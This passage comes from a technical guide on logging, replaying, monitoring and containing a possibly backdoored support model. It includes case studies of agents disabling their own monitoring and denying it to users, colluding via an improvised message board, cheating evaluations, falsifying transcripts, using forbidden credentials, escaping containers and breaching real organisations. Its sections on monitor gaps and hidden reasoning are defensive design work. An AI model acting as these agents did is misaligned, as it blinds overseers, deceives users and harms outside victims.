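| One layer's activations at 16 bits | 10,240 | 768 GB | 69 TB |

Each alternative takes eight bytes, four for the token number and four for its probability. The company can sharply reduce storage by keeping alternatives only for the model's replies. Replies average 300 tokens, for a total of 15 million tokens and 2.4 GB a day. Each token's activations at one layer are 5,120 numbers (the model's hidden size), stored at two bytes each. Recording all layers of a 64-layer model would take about 49 TB a day.

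The company keeps every token number, because the text takes little space to store and can't be replaced. It keeps the alternatives for a week, mainly to see how close the model came to a different answer. It stores no activations, because recording them would slow the service and an inspector can recompute them, apart from small numerical differences, by running the logged tokens through the same model.

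Some operators log only a random sample of requests. If a backdoor affected ten requests a day, a 1% sample would have about a 10% chance of including one on a given day and a 95% chance over 30 days. The operator might eventually discover the problem but could identify only about one in a hundred affected customers. Sampling is therefore a poor choice for the text itself, though it is suitable for details that are expensive to record.

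Another way to save space is to hold detailed records briefly and keep them only when a monitor raises an alarm. An hour of one layer's activations is 32 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk. For the support model, the company holds the alternatives and the full host record this way, and saves the hour before and after each alarm. This keeps no detailed record of an attack the monitor misses, so the company also saves a random 1% of conversations in the same detail.

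### Why a replay can give a different answer

A replay runs a logged request again to check whether the model on record produced the logged answer. An exact match would confirm that it did, but the same files, input and seed can produce different text.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. Working from the left, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs round far more finely, but the order of their additions depends on how many other requests they are handling and how much of a conversation is already in memory. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

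*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely token. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server running SGLang, a program similar to vLLM. The model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%).

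vLLM and SGLang both have modes that fix the order of calculation. Xin and colleagues measured delays per output token 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's mode and 1.6 to 6.3 times as long in SGLang's. Turning on such a mode for selected requests may not help much: in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required it cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%.

These modes do not always work, either. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the models' internal scores bit by bit. Three of four deterministic configurations matched in every test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but all four produced mismatches on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. A small difference in scores need not change the text, however. *Vosti* and *Detent* each present a new system that passed the paper's own tests, and the *Detent* system added only 4–17% to the delay per token. The company could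 use such a system once independent tests confirm the results, but for now it serves the model normally and allows for small differences when it replays.

### Checking a logged answer against the model

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a suitable arrangement. The gateway logs each input, output and seed, along with the exact model and code version. An isolated server then checks a random sample using trusted copies of the model and code. The serving machine must not be able to predict which requests the isolated server will check.

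The verifier doesn't generate a new reply, because one different token would make the rest impossible to compare. It feeds the logged input and output through the model together and calculates what the model would have chosen at each position. This typically processes tokens three to five times as fast as generating them. With the sampling method that vLLM uses, the score of token i is

z_i = ℓ_i + T g_i

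where ℓ is the model's own score, T the temperature and g a random number that the seed determines. The model should choose the token with the highest z. The verifier measures how far the logged token y falls short:

δ = max(z_i) − z_y

If δ is zero, the two agree. A small δ probably comes from rounding, while a large one suggests a different model, different settings or interference. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly.

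| Check | What it looked for | Result | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token scores (Karvonen and colleagues) | A 4-bit copy in place of the 16-bit model | Almost perfect detection within 300 tokens | 1% |
| Activation fingerprints (Karvonen and colleagues) | The same | Almost perfect detection within 2 tokens | 1% |
| Token classes (Rinberg and colleagues) | Data hidden in replies | At most 0.5% of traffic could carry hidden data | 1% or 0.01% |

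The first result is encouraging for the company, because its average reply is 300 tokens long. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On one model, the standard test could not reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the verifier had to allow for several types of GPU. The company should therefore replay on the same type of GPU it uses to serve the model.

As the server generates a reply, it records a fingerprint, which is a compressed summary of the model's activations. In a harder test with two types of GPU, the fingerprint needed 7.25 bytes per token, or about 0.5 GB a day for the company. It doesn't verify that the model chose its tokens properly, so it can only supplement the token check.

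The false-positive rate in the last row is uncertain because Rinberg and colleagues give it as 10⁻² in their abstract and 10⁻² percent in the body. If the rate is per token, the company's 15 million output tokens would produce 150,000 false flags a day at the higher rate and 1,500 at the lower.

Even a low rate of harmless mismatches adds up when a verifier runs continuously. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found harmless mismatches in 0.40–1.75% of tokens, but in 41–87% of replies. With the thresholds of Rinberg and colleagues, an alarm triggered by the first suspicious token went off in almost every harmless series of 250 replies.

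Their alternative builds up evidence over many replies. The verifier first measures how often harmless replies contain a mismatch at a position where the gap between the two highest values of z exceeds some threshold, and sets a cautious upper limit q on that rate. It then starts with evidence of 1 and multiplies it after each reply by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if it does not. The verifier sets λ from earlier replies only. If q is 10%, the largest λ allowed is 5, so a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and a reply without one halves it. The full method averages the evidence from seven thresholds and raises an alarm at 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1%, however long the verifier runs.

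This method detected the simpler of two kinds of leak in every simulated series, after a median of 6 to 14 replies. It missed some slower leaks by a better-informed attacker, including one of 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking a 16-character password would take about 14 of the company's replies. The 1% limit holds only while the requests and software resemble those used for calibration, so the company would have to recalibrate if, for example, a product recall changed what customers ask about.

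The company replays 1% of its requests, or 500 a day. The replays can reveal an unapproved adapter, a damaged file or an ordinary software fault. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that lowered the quality of answers for weeks before anyone noticed. Neither the replays nor an audit of the training would reveal a backdoor in the approved weights.

### Privacy and retention

The log soon becomes more sensitive than the data used for tuning. In one day it records 300 MB of customers' messages and replies, over seven times the size of the ticket archive.

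Replay needs the exact input, which redaction changes by removing personal details. The company therefore keeps two copies. Reviewers use a redacted copy, in which a code replaces each customer's name. The full copy stays encrypted, and two people have to agree before anyone can open an entry. The system records each time they do.

| Record | Kept for | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Full text and token numbers | 90 days | Two authorised people together |
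| Redacted text | One year | Reviewers |
| Table linking codes to customers | One year | Two authorised people together |
| Hashes, settings, times and decisions | Two years | Auditors and the security lead |

If someone discovers a false warranty answer after six months, staff can search the redacted replies and use the table to contact the customers. The redacted copy remains personal data under European law while that table exists.

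The company can delete old text and still keep a log that nobody can alter. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a hash of the content and the decision, while the encrypted content is stored separately. Staff can erase the content, add an entry recording the deletion, and still verify the chain. The company should mix a random secret into each content hash and erase that secret along with the text. Otherwise somebody could recover an eight-digit order number from its hash by trying all 100 million possibilities.

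Separate keys also limit what an auditor can read. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a different key for every event, so an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can receive the keys to only those three. This works only if the operator keeps control of the master key, which can decrypt every entry.

Some business customers require that a supplier keep nothing. The company could then log only the time, settings, token count and monitor decisions. A monitor can still read each message as it passes, but nobody can replay an answer or search for a trigger later, so this log is too limited for a suspect model. The company should send these customers to its staff or to a model it has more reason to trust. It could also encrypt the log with a key that only the customer holds, if the customer accepts that.

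Not storing data protects it better than promising to delete it later. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement.

### Legal duties and cloud providers

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao and colleagues, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

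An ordinary customer-support model is not on the high-risk list. It could become high-risk if the company used it to evaluate its support staff, a use that Annex III covers. Even then, the 90-day limit on full text might be lawful, because Article 12 requires logging events and does not generally require recording every word. Zhao and colleagues note that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. But European data-protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. The company should write down a reason for each retention period it chooses.

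A legal duty to keep logs also relies on an honest operator. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates twenty ways of governing AI in use and finds that fifteen rely on technology already deployed commercially, but the paper's analysis of possible adversaries found that this readiness holds only if the operator cooperates. Ansari adds that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring training does, and that the law on query monitoring is less developed than the technology.

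A company that rents a hosted model depends partly on the provider's log. In 2025, Amazon's Bedrock recorded who had called a model and when, and made that history available for 90 days. It did not keep the text unless the customer turned on a separate log, which went to the customer's own storage. Microsoft's Azure could keep prompts and replies for up to 30 days to investigate abuse, and Google's Vertex AI cached them for up to 24 hours by default. These terms change often and vary with the model and contract. None of these defaults would have kept the full text for the 90 days the company wants, so it would have to run its own gateway and log in front of a hosted model too.

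## Reviewing the log and setting alarms

A person or a program has to read the log soon enough to act on it, and the company's staff can't read 50,000 conversations a day. The company therefore decides which outputs to check before they take effect, which to check afterwards, and how many alarms its staff can handle.

### Blocking an output or reviewing it later

A blocking monitor delays each output until it passes a check. If the model writes 30 tokens a second, an average reply of 300 tokens takes ten seconds, and the customer normally reads it as it appears. If the monitor has to check the whole reply at once, the customer waits ten seconds plus the time for the check before seeing any of it. Staff would need 833 hours a day to check every reply at one minute each.

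Blocking also interrupts harmless work. After a model designed for long tasks misbehaved during internal use, OpenAI built a monitor that can pause a session and ask the user to review it. The user can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to reduce unnecessary pauses.

Later review, or asynchronous monitoring, lets the model carry on while a monitor reads what it has done. This adds no delay, but OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an action may already be complete when the monitor finds a problem, and that stopping the conversation does not undo it. The same long-task model once published its results on GitHub, although it was instructed to post them only to Slack, a workplace chat program. OpenAI closed the GitHub page quickly, but others had already seen the method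 and used it in their own work.

OpenAI combines the two approaches for GPT-6 Astra, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's activations as it writes. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the output while a separate check determines whether to block it, so only suspicious replies are delayed. OpenAI uses asynchronous monitoring to catch agents that act outside their instructions. This monitoring can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that it may miss misbehaviour or intervene too late.

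The support company can do much the same. Its gateway runs quick checks on every reply before sending it, and slower monitors read the log afterwards. Staff who find a false warranty answer the next morning can usually correct it, but they can't take back a password that the model has sent to a stranger.

### Actions that should wait for approval

The software should wait for a person's approval before any action that is hard to reverse, exposes private data or gives the model more access. OpenAI's guide recommends human approval for "consequential actions". The Astra system card describes several such actions that the model took without asking during simulated coding work. It used a credential that it had found in a running service, changed a safeguard on live software, and gave a recurring agent broader permissions than the job required. The software could have paused for approval before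 each one.

For money, the company can compare the cost of a check with the loss it might prevent. Checking is worthwhile on average if

p > c / H

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the cost of the check and H is the loss. A five-minute check by someone who earns $30 an hour costs $2.50. For a $50 refund, that pays only if more than 5% of refunds are wrong, while for a $500 refund the figure is 0.5%. This supports the company's plan to let the model issue refunds of up to $50 within a daily limit and have a person approve larger ones.

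A person should also approve any change to a customer's address or payment details, any deletion of a record, and any transfer of customer data outside the company. The model should not be able to request changes to its own permissions or monitoring.

The approver needs to see the exact order number, amount and recipient that the tool will use, since the model's summary could be wrong. Too many requests would make approval ineffective, because people who approve hundreds of harmless actions in a row tend to stop reading the requests.

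### Monitors in order of cost

| Monitor | Cost for the company | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Almost nothing | Refunds over the limit, unlisted links, card numbers | Anything nobody wrote a rule for |
| Traffic and volume alarms | Almost nothing | Sudden changes in size or number | A few bad replies a day |
| Classifiers on text or activations | Small | Familiar kinds of harm | Behaviour unlike the training examples |
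| A second model that reads whole sequences | High if it reads everything | Steps that are harmful only in combination | Cases that the cheaper monitors never pass on |
| People | About five minutes an alarm | Cases that need knowledge of the business | Small signs, especially when they are tired |

**Fixed rules** are the only monitors in the table whose results staff can fully predict, so the company uses them for every hard limit. They run before an output leaves, so a rule on links, for example, can block any reply with an address outside the company's website.

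**Volume alarms** compare a count with its usual level. Suppose the model normally tells 20 customers an hour that their warranty has expired. If these cases arrive independently, an alarm set at 34 an hour would go off by chance about twice a month. The alarm would quickly reveal a fault that affected every warranty question. But a backdoor that produced five false answers a day would raise the average only from 20 to 20.2 an hour, which no such alarm could detect.

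**Classifiers** give each request or reply a score. A text classifier reads the words, while an activation classifier, or probe, uses activations that the model has already computed. The simplest probe averages over the n tokens of a text:

s = (1/n) Σ w · x_i

Here x_i is the list of activations for token i, and w is a list of weights the probe learned from labelled examples. The monitor raises an alarm if s exceeds a threshold. For the company's model, computing s takes 5,120 multiplications per token, compared with about 32 billion to run the model.

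In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes classified requests about as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones, partly because averaging token scores dilutes a short harmful passage. For example, ten suspicious tokens are only a thousandth of a 10,000-token conversation. Kramár and colleagues got better results with a probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average. Their methods did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their requests.

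The company also has no examples of its model's backdoor, if there is one. It can train a probe on invented cases of false warranty answers or leaked data, but a real backdoor may produce different activations. The weight-difference monitor that Zhong and Raghunathan tested needs no such examples, so it would be a useful addition.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 5 of the company's 50,000 daily requests lead to a bad answer or action. A monitor catches all five, with a false-positive rate of 1.2%. The number of false alarms is

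49,995 × 0.012 ≈ 600

Staff therefore receive 605 alarms, and fewer than one in 120 is real. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than six people. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real. The company could raise the alarm threshold to get closer to that rate, but it would then miss some of the five bad cases.

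OpenAI's simulation for the Astra system card shows the same pattern in coding work. OpenAI had Astra take the next turn in 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged 13.62% of tasks at levels 1 and 2, and 34 tasks (0.063%) at level 3 or above. If the company's monitor flagged requests at these rates, it would raise about 6,800 minor alarms a day, which would take 570 hours to review, and 31 serious ones, which would take under three hours. Severity ratings therefore help, if they are accurate. Level 4, for behaviour that forms part of a wider misaligned plan, had only ever been triggered by false alarms or artificial tests.

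The false-positive rate in service can also be higher than the target staff set. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) chose thresholds for activation monitors from samples of harmless activity. On one benchmark of tool-using agents, with 100 harmless samples and a 10% limit, the actual rate was 18.67%. The rate can exceed the limit by chance or because new activity differs from the sample. If the company's monitor exceeded its target by the same proportion, staff would have about 94 hours of alarms a day instead of 50.

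A very small sample may not support any threshold. On another benchmark, which had only 23 harmless samples, the method did not set one. Even if none of the 23 exceeded a threshold, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. To support a 1.2% limit at the same confidence, the company needs at least 249 harmless conversations, none of which exceed the threshold. It can easily collect that many, but should choose them from different seasons and products.

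### What a second stage saves and misses

The company can have another model read the 605 flagged conversations and pass only the worrying ones to staff. The flagged conversations are 1.2% of its traffic, so reading them takes little extra computing. The table covers three assumed levels of performance for this second stage.

| Set-up | False alarms a day | Bad cases that reach staff | Review time |
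|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 600 | 5 | 50 hours |
| Second stage keeps 90% of bad cases and 5% of false alarms | 30 | 4.5 | 2.9 hours |
| The same, but it keeps 20% of false alarms | 120 | 4.5 | 10.4 hours |
| Stricter second stage keeps 60% of bad cases and 1% of false alarms | 6 | 3 | 45 minutes |

In the second row, the company saves over 47 hours of work a day and misses one more bad case every two days. The third row may be more realistic, because the first monitor has already flagged every conversation that reaches this stage. A model that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary conversations may wrongly flag a larger share of these. Staff should therefore test the second stage on conversations that the first monitor flagged.

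The second stage can't catch anything the first monitor misses. To look for such cases, the second model can also read a random 1% of unflagged conversations, about 500 a day. At this rate, if the first monitor missed one bad case a day, the company would need almost ten months for a 95% chance of finding even one.

In published tests, combinations like this have worked well. Kramár and colleagues accepted requests whose probe score was below one threshold, flagged those above a second, higher threshold, and sent only those in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Flash received 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that adding a probe typically gave the same performance with a half to a third of the compute. The exception was the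 largest model in that study, which performed better without the probe.

OpenAI has built a larger version, which it described in August 2026. Activation classifiers run at every token the model produces and pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each more capable and more expensive than the last. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards in the tool actions, any available reasoning and the whole course of the work. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, and the 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm begins.

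Before this, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. The wider coverage is probably as important as the layers, because a monitor can't detect anything in a job it doesn't cover.

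### Judging sequences of actions

A rule applied to one action at a time can allow every step of a harmful plan. OpenAI made this argument in July 2026 about models that work for hours or days. In one of its examples, a model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. A credential scanner blocked its first attempt, but the model then got past the scanner in a series of steps. OpenAI concluded that a monitor should also assess what outcome the sequence of actions is working towards.

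OpenAI tested its new monitor by replaying a small set of earlier failures. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than the previous safeguards had, and OpenAI rated all the ones the monitor missed as low severity. That rating looks too low in at least one case, where the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it was allowed to stop on its machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out. It would be safer to rate an action by what it would have done if it had worked.

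The support model's conversations are short, but the same problem can occur. A customer with a $200 order could ask for four refunds of $50, each within the limit. A fixed rule can catch this by adding up the refunds for each order. It could not catch a model that looks up an order, suggests that the customer report it as damaged, and then issues a refund, because each step is permitted. Only a monitor that reads the whole conversation can detect that the model suggested the claim.

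Reading sequences takes more compute because the monitor may read the same text repeatedly. If it rereads a ten-turn conversation after every turn, it reads 55 turns of text instead of ten. The company can avoid most of this rereading by running the monitor only before a tool call that changes something and again when the conversation ends.

### The October 2026 cases

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened their own monitoring during ordinary coding work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates one case to 3 October. A researcher had asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from staff feedback in Slack and told it not to post there. The agent took that instruction as a reason to turn off alerts to the security team. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them, and the agent told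 the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

OpenAI discovered the other case on 6 October. While copying a design from existing code, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed the monitor from the program it was working on. The automated test meant to guarantee monitoring also changed, so it no longer protected against the removal. When the user asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor, it denied doing so.

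The alarm system also failed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the system gave neither case the top severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and nothing stopped either run automatically. OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent that was itself still monitored launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. Ghaffary notes in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (2026) that OpenAI listed no outside parties as affected.

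OpenAI says, "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior." The models may not understand why monitoring matters, or they may tend to evade it. To find out, OpenAI plans to run paired tests, restart agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examine their activations.

An operator can fix the design without knowing the answer. Monitoring belongs in the control plane, where a job cannot change it for any reason. OpenAI has updated the automatic reviewer of its coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring, but that reviewer was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures. OpenAI's plan to shut down any workload without adequate monitoring is stronger, because it doesn't depend on recognising an attempt to disable it.

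In the company's case, the gateway sends every reply through the monitor and holds it if the monitor does not respond. The thresholds, the rules and the list of people who receive alarms are in the control plane. No job can start without a monitor, even if an engineer or another program requests it.

The company should also set an alarm that goes off when the first monitor stops flagging conversations. If traffic is steady, this monitor flags about 25 an hour, so an hour with none almost certainly means that it has failed. A quiet hour after the second stage is less informative, because at about 35 alarms a day, roughly one hour in four would pass without one. To check that alarms reach people, the control plane compares the number of alarms the monitor recorded with the number staff acknowledged. In the Sol case, this comparison would have revealed the gap.

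### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The Astra system card gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly on a task. Its actions can look the same as an honest mistake, but its reasoning may reveal the intention.

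The October cases partly support this view. OpenAI could report that both agents had considered whether to keep the monitor, presumably because it had access to their reasoning. The agents' messages to their users did not mention this, and one of the messages was false.

However, OpenAI expressed serious reservations in 2026. The Astra system card reports that Astra's reasoning is less useful to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly because it is shorter and often leaves out the evidence. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI gave the models instructions about the wording or content of their reasoning, Astra followed them in 60.9% of passages of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Astra escaped detection in some tests where OpenAI told it to hide misbehaviour.

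The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve only those that take a person under four minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, and it did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

Monitors that saw the actions as well as the reasoning generally did much better than those that saw only the reasoning. In one test, OpenAI merely told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, and that monitor then caught fewer of its attacks. A monitor with the full record caught every attack. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so a task that requires long written reasoning should still leave evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless calls for auditing methods that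 go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

Training can make the problem worse, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to produce it without behaving any better. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training. It saw no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that strong enough training pressure of this kind would reduce monitorability. The company should therefore never use its reasoning monitor's scores to train the support model.

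A suspect model's reasoning is even less trustworthy, because the uploader may have trained the model to write innocent explanations. A model that mentions a rule in its reasoning may still break it. In the UK institute's simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra often considered which targets were permitted and then attacked ones that were not.

The company can still use incriminating reasoning as strong evidence. Suppose it appears in 40% of bad conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones. After the second stage in the example, about 13% of alarms are real. If an alarm comes with incriminating reasoning, the chance that it is real rises to 98%. If the reasoning looks innocent, the chance falls only to 8%, so a reviewer should not dismiss an alarm just because the model gave a good explanation. Reviewers should check the tool records and the customer's order first and read the model's reasoning last.

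## Testing the containment and stopping a run

Alarms are useful only if the barriers around a job work and someone can stop the job. A firewall rule can fail without any visible sign, and so can a stop command that nobody has used for months. So the company attacks its own barriers before each job and keeps testing them while the job runs.

### Checks before and during a job

Before a job starts, the control plane runs a small test program in the virtual machine that the job will use. The machine has its final settings but doesn't yet contain the model or any customer data.

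| Check | Passing result | When |
|---|---|---|
| Try forbidden connections, name lookups and writes to read-only disks | Every attempt fails | Before each job; network tests every ten minutes during service |
| Trigger a harmless alarm | The person on call receives it within a minute | Before each job, and once a week at night |
| Compare live settings with the release record | No differences | Before each job, then hourly |
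| Use a decoy credential | An alarm names the job and the decoy | Before each job |
| Stop a test job | Output and traffic end within five minutes | Monthly |

The tuning machine should have no network device. To check for forbidden connections from the serving machine, a test program there tries to reach a public address, the ticket archive, the payment system and the control plane, and to look up an outside name. The company runs a server on the internet to receive these attempts, and the test passes only if nothing arrives there. An error message inside the machine is weaker evidence, because a request can leave the network even if no answer comes back.

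The inner firewall normally blocks all the test traffic, so none of it reaches the outer firewall. Staff have to test the outer firewall separately, from a machine placed between the two, or a fault in it could go unnoticed for months.

During service, hostile code on the serving machine could interfere with the test program, so the repeated tests run from a small separate machine under the same network rules. With a test every ten minutes, a newly opened path would be detected after about five minutes on average. At a cap of 1 Mbit/s, 75 MB could leave in the ten minutes between tests, which is another reason to keep the ticket archive out of this zone.

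**Live settings.** The control plane reads the active rules from each firewall and server, because the approved file may never have been loaded. OpenAI warns that gaps can arise from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. Checking the whole configuration each time catches these gaps more reliably than reviewing each change separately.

A decoy credential looks like a real password or access key but opens nothing. No legitimate program uses it, so almost any use is a reason to investigate. The company leaves one on the serving machine and another in each job's temporary storage.

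It can also add 20 invented customers to the 20,000 tickets and have the gateway search every reply for their details. If 1,000 randomly chosen tickets leaked through replies, there would be about a 63% chance that they included at least one invented customer. These decoys can't reveal a thief who never uses them or a leak that doesn't include them.

Staff use a harmless job to rehearse stopping a run, and measure the time from the alarm to the last output. Some rehearsals should include a fault, such as an on-call employee who does not answer or an automatic stop that fails.

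In July 2026, OpenAI's staff received alarms but did not stop the activity in time. In August, the company added automated tests and decoys to its plans. It also began building a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company by task or type of agent.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The incident began in ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models had no direct internet access but could use the company's shared package service. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report and gives times in UTC.

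| Date | What staff knew | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no stop | Agents continued to exchange messages |
| 27 June | An alarm led responders to an evaluation that was misusing the package service | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop | Agents kept control of the service until 4 July |
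| 5 July | The service had failed, and responders found that an intruder had administrator access | They shut it down, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials | A rebuilt service came online early the next day |
| 7 July | Staff had blocked the known flaw and removed the shared credential from new jobs | OpenAI restarted the cybersecurity evaluations | Agents reached the internet six minutes into 8 July |
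| 11–13 July | OpenAI had not detected the new activity | None | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alarm at 12:03 showed unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 | In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a host |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials linked the runs to Hugging Face's break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation | The wider investigation began |

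At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own models were probably responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the incident had affected its data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the missed signals in May and June. The decision on 27 June not to stop the evaluation was a serious mistake, because responders already knew that the agents were using the package service to reach other systems. Stopping that run would have ended the agents' control of the service about a week earlier. It might not have prevented the July breach, because later runs used a different, previously unknown flaw.

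The restart on 7 July probably mattered more. Responders had closed the route they knew about, but the evaluation still depended on a shared service with a path out. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the message board or its importance. So they approved a repair to one service without knowing that agents had learned to cooperate through it.

Several controls had failed by then:

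- The network limits depended on the package service, which had flaws of its own.
- Jobs shared one credential for that service.
- Monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover all evaluations.
- Staff who received warnings did not pass their full meaning to the people who could stop or redesign the work.
- A host still had a publicly known kernel flaw on 19 July, which agents used to get out of a container.

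Some controls worked. A security tool detected the activity on 27 June, and network rules blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet on 9 July. Blocking one attempt gives responders time only if they act on the alarm before the next attempt.

OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but a page might not have stopped the run, because staff had received a valid alarm on 27 June and let the run continue.

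### OpenAI's account and METR's

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7–13 July. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

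The two accounts agree that the agents were trying to get a passing score by cheating. OpenAI describes a search for solutions, while METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the scoring program worked, because they expected it to reject a correct answer obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up that check. Hiding the answers more carefully might therefore have done little to stop the attack.

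OpenAI's and METR's accounts of record tampering are harder to reconcile. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the transcripts METR evaluated.

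METR's report does not independently confirm OpenAI's account of its own decisions. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, its planned repairs or the events of 19 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says no important redaction went unexplained. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. It had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The report provides strong evidence for the broad pattern of the attack but weaker evidence for exact counts.

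### Anthropic's misconfigured test environments

OpenAI's models had to exploit flaws to reach the internet, whereas Anthropic's could use a connection that nobody had closed. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) groups the six runs into three incidents, the earliest in April.

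The evaluations ran in an environment from Irregular, an outside testing firm. The models were told in their instructions that everything was a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic, a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environment connected to the internet, and neither company knew.

| Model | Consequence | Behaviour when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
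| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it took credentials from one organisation and reached several hundred rows of its data | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems | Convinced itself that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish this. It also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This fairly explains how they began, since a connection test before the first run would probably have revealed the mistake. But it is less convincing for the Opus runs, because the model recognised that the target was real and carried on.

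Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have checked all internet paths beforehand, monitored the runs live, or read the records more thoroughly. A small sample of records would not have been enough, because a random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six bad ones.

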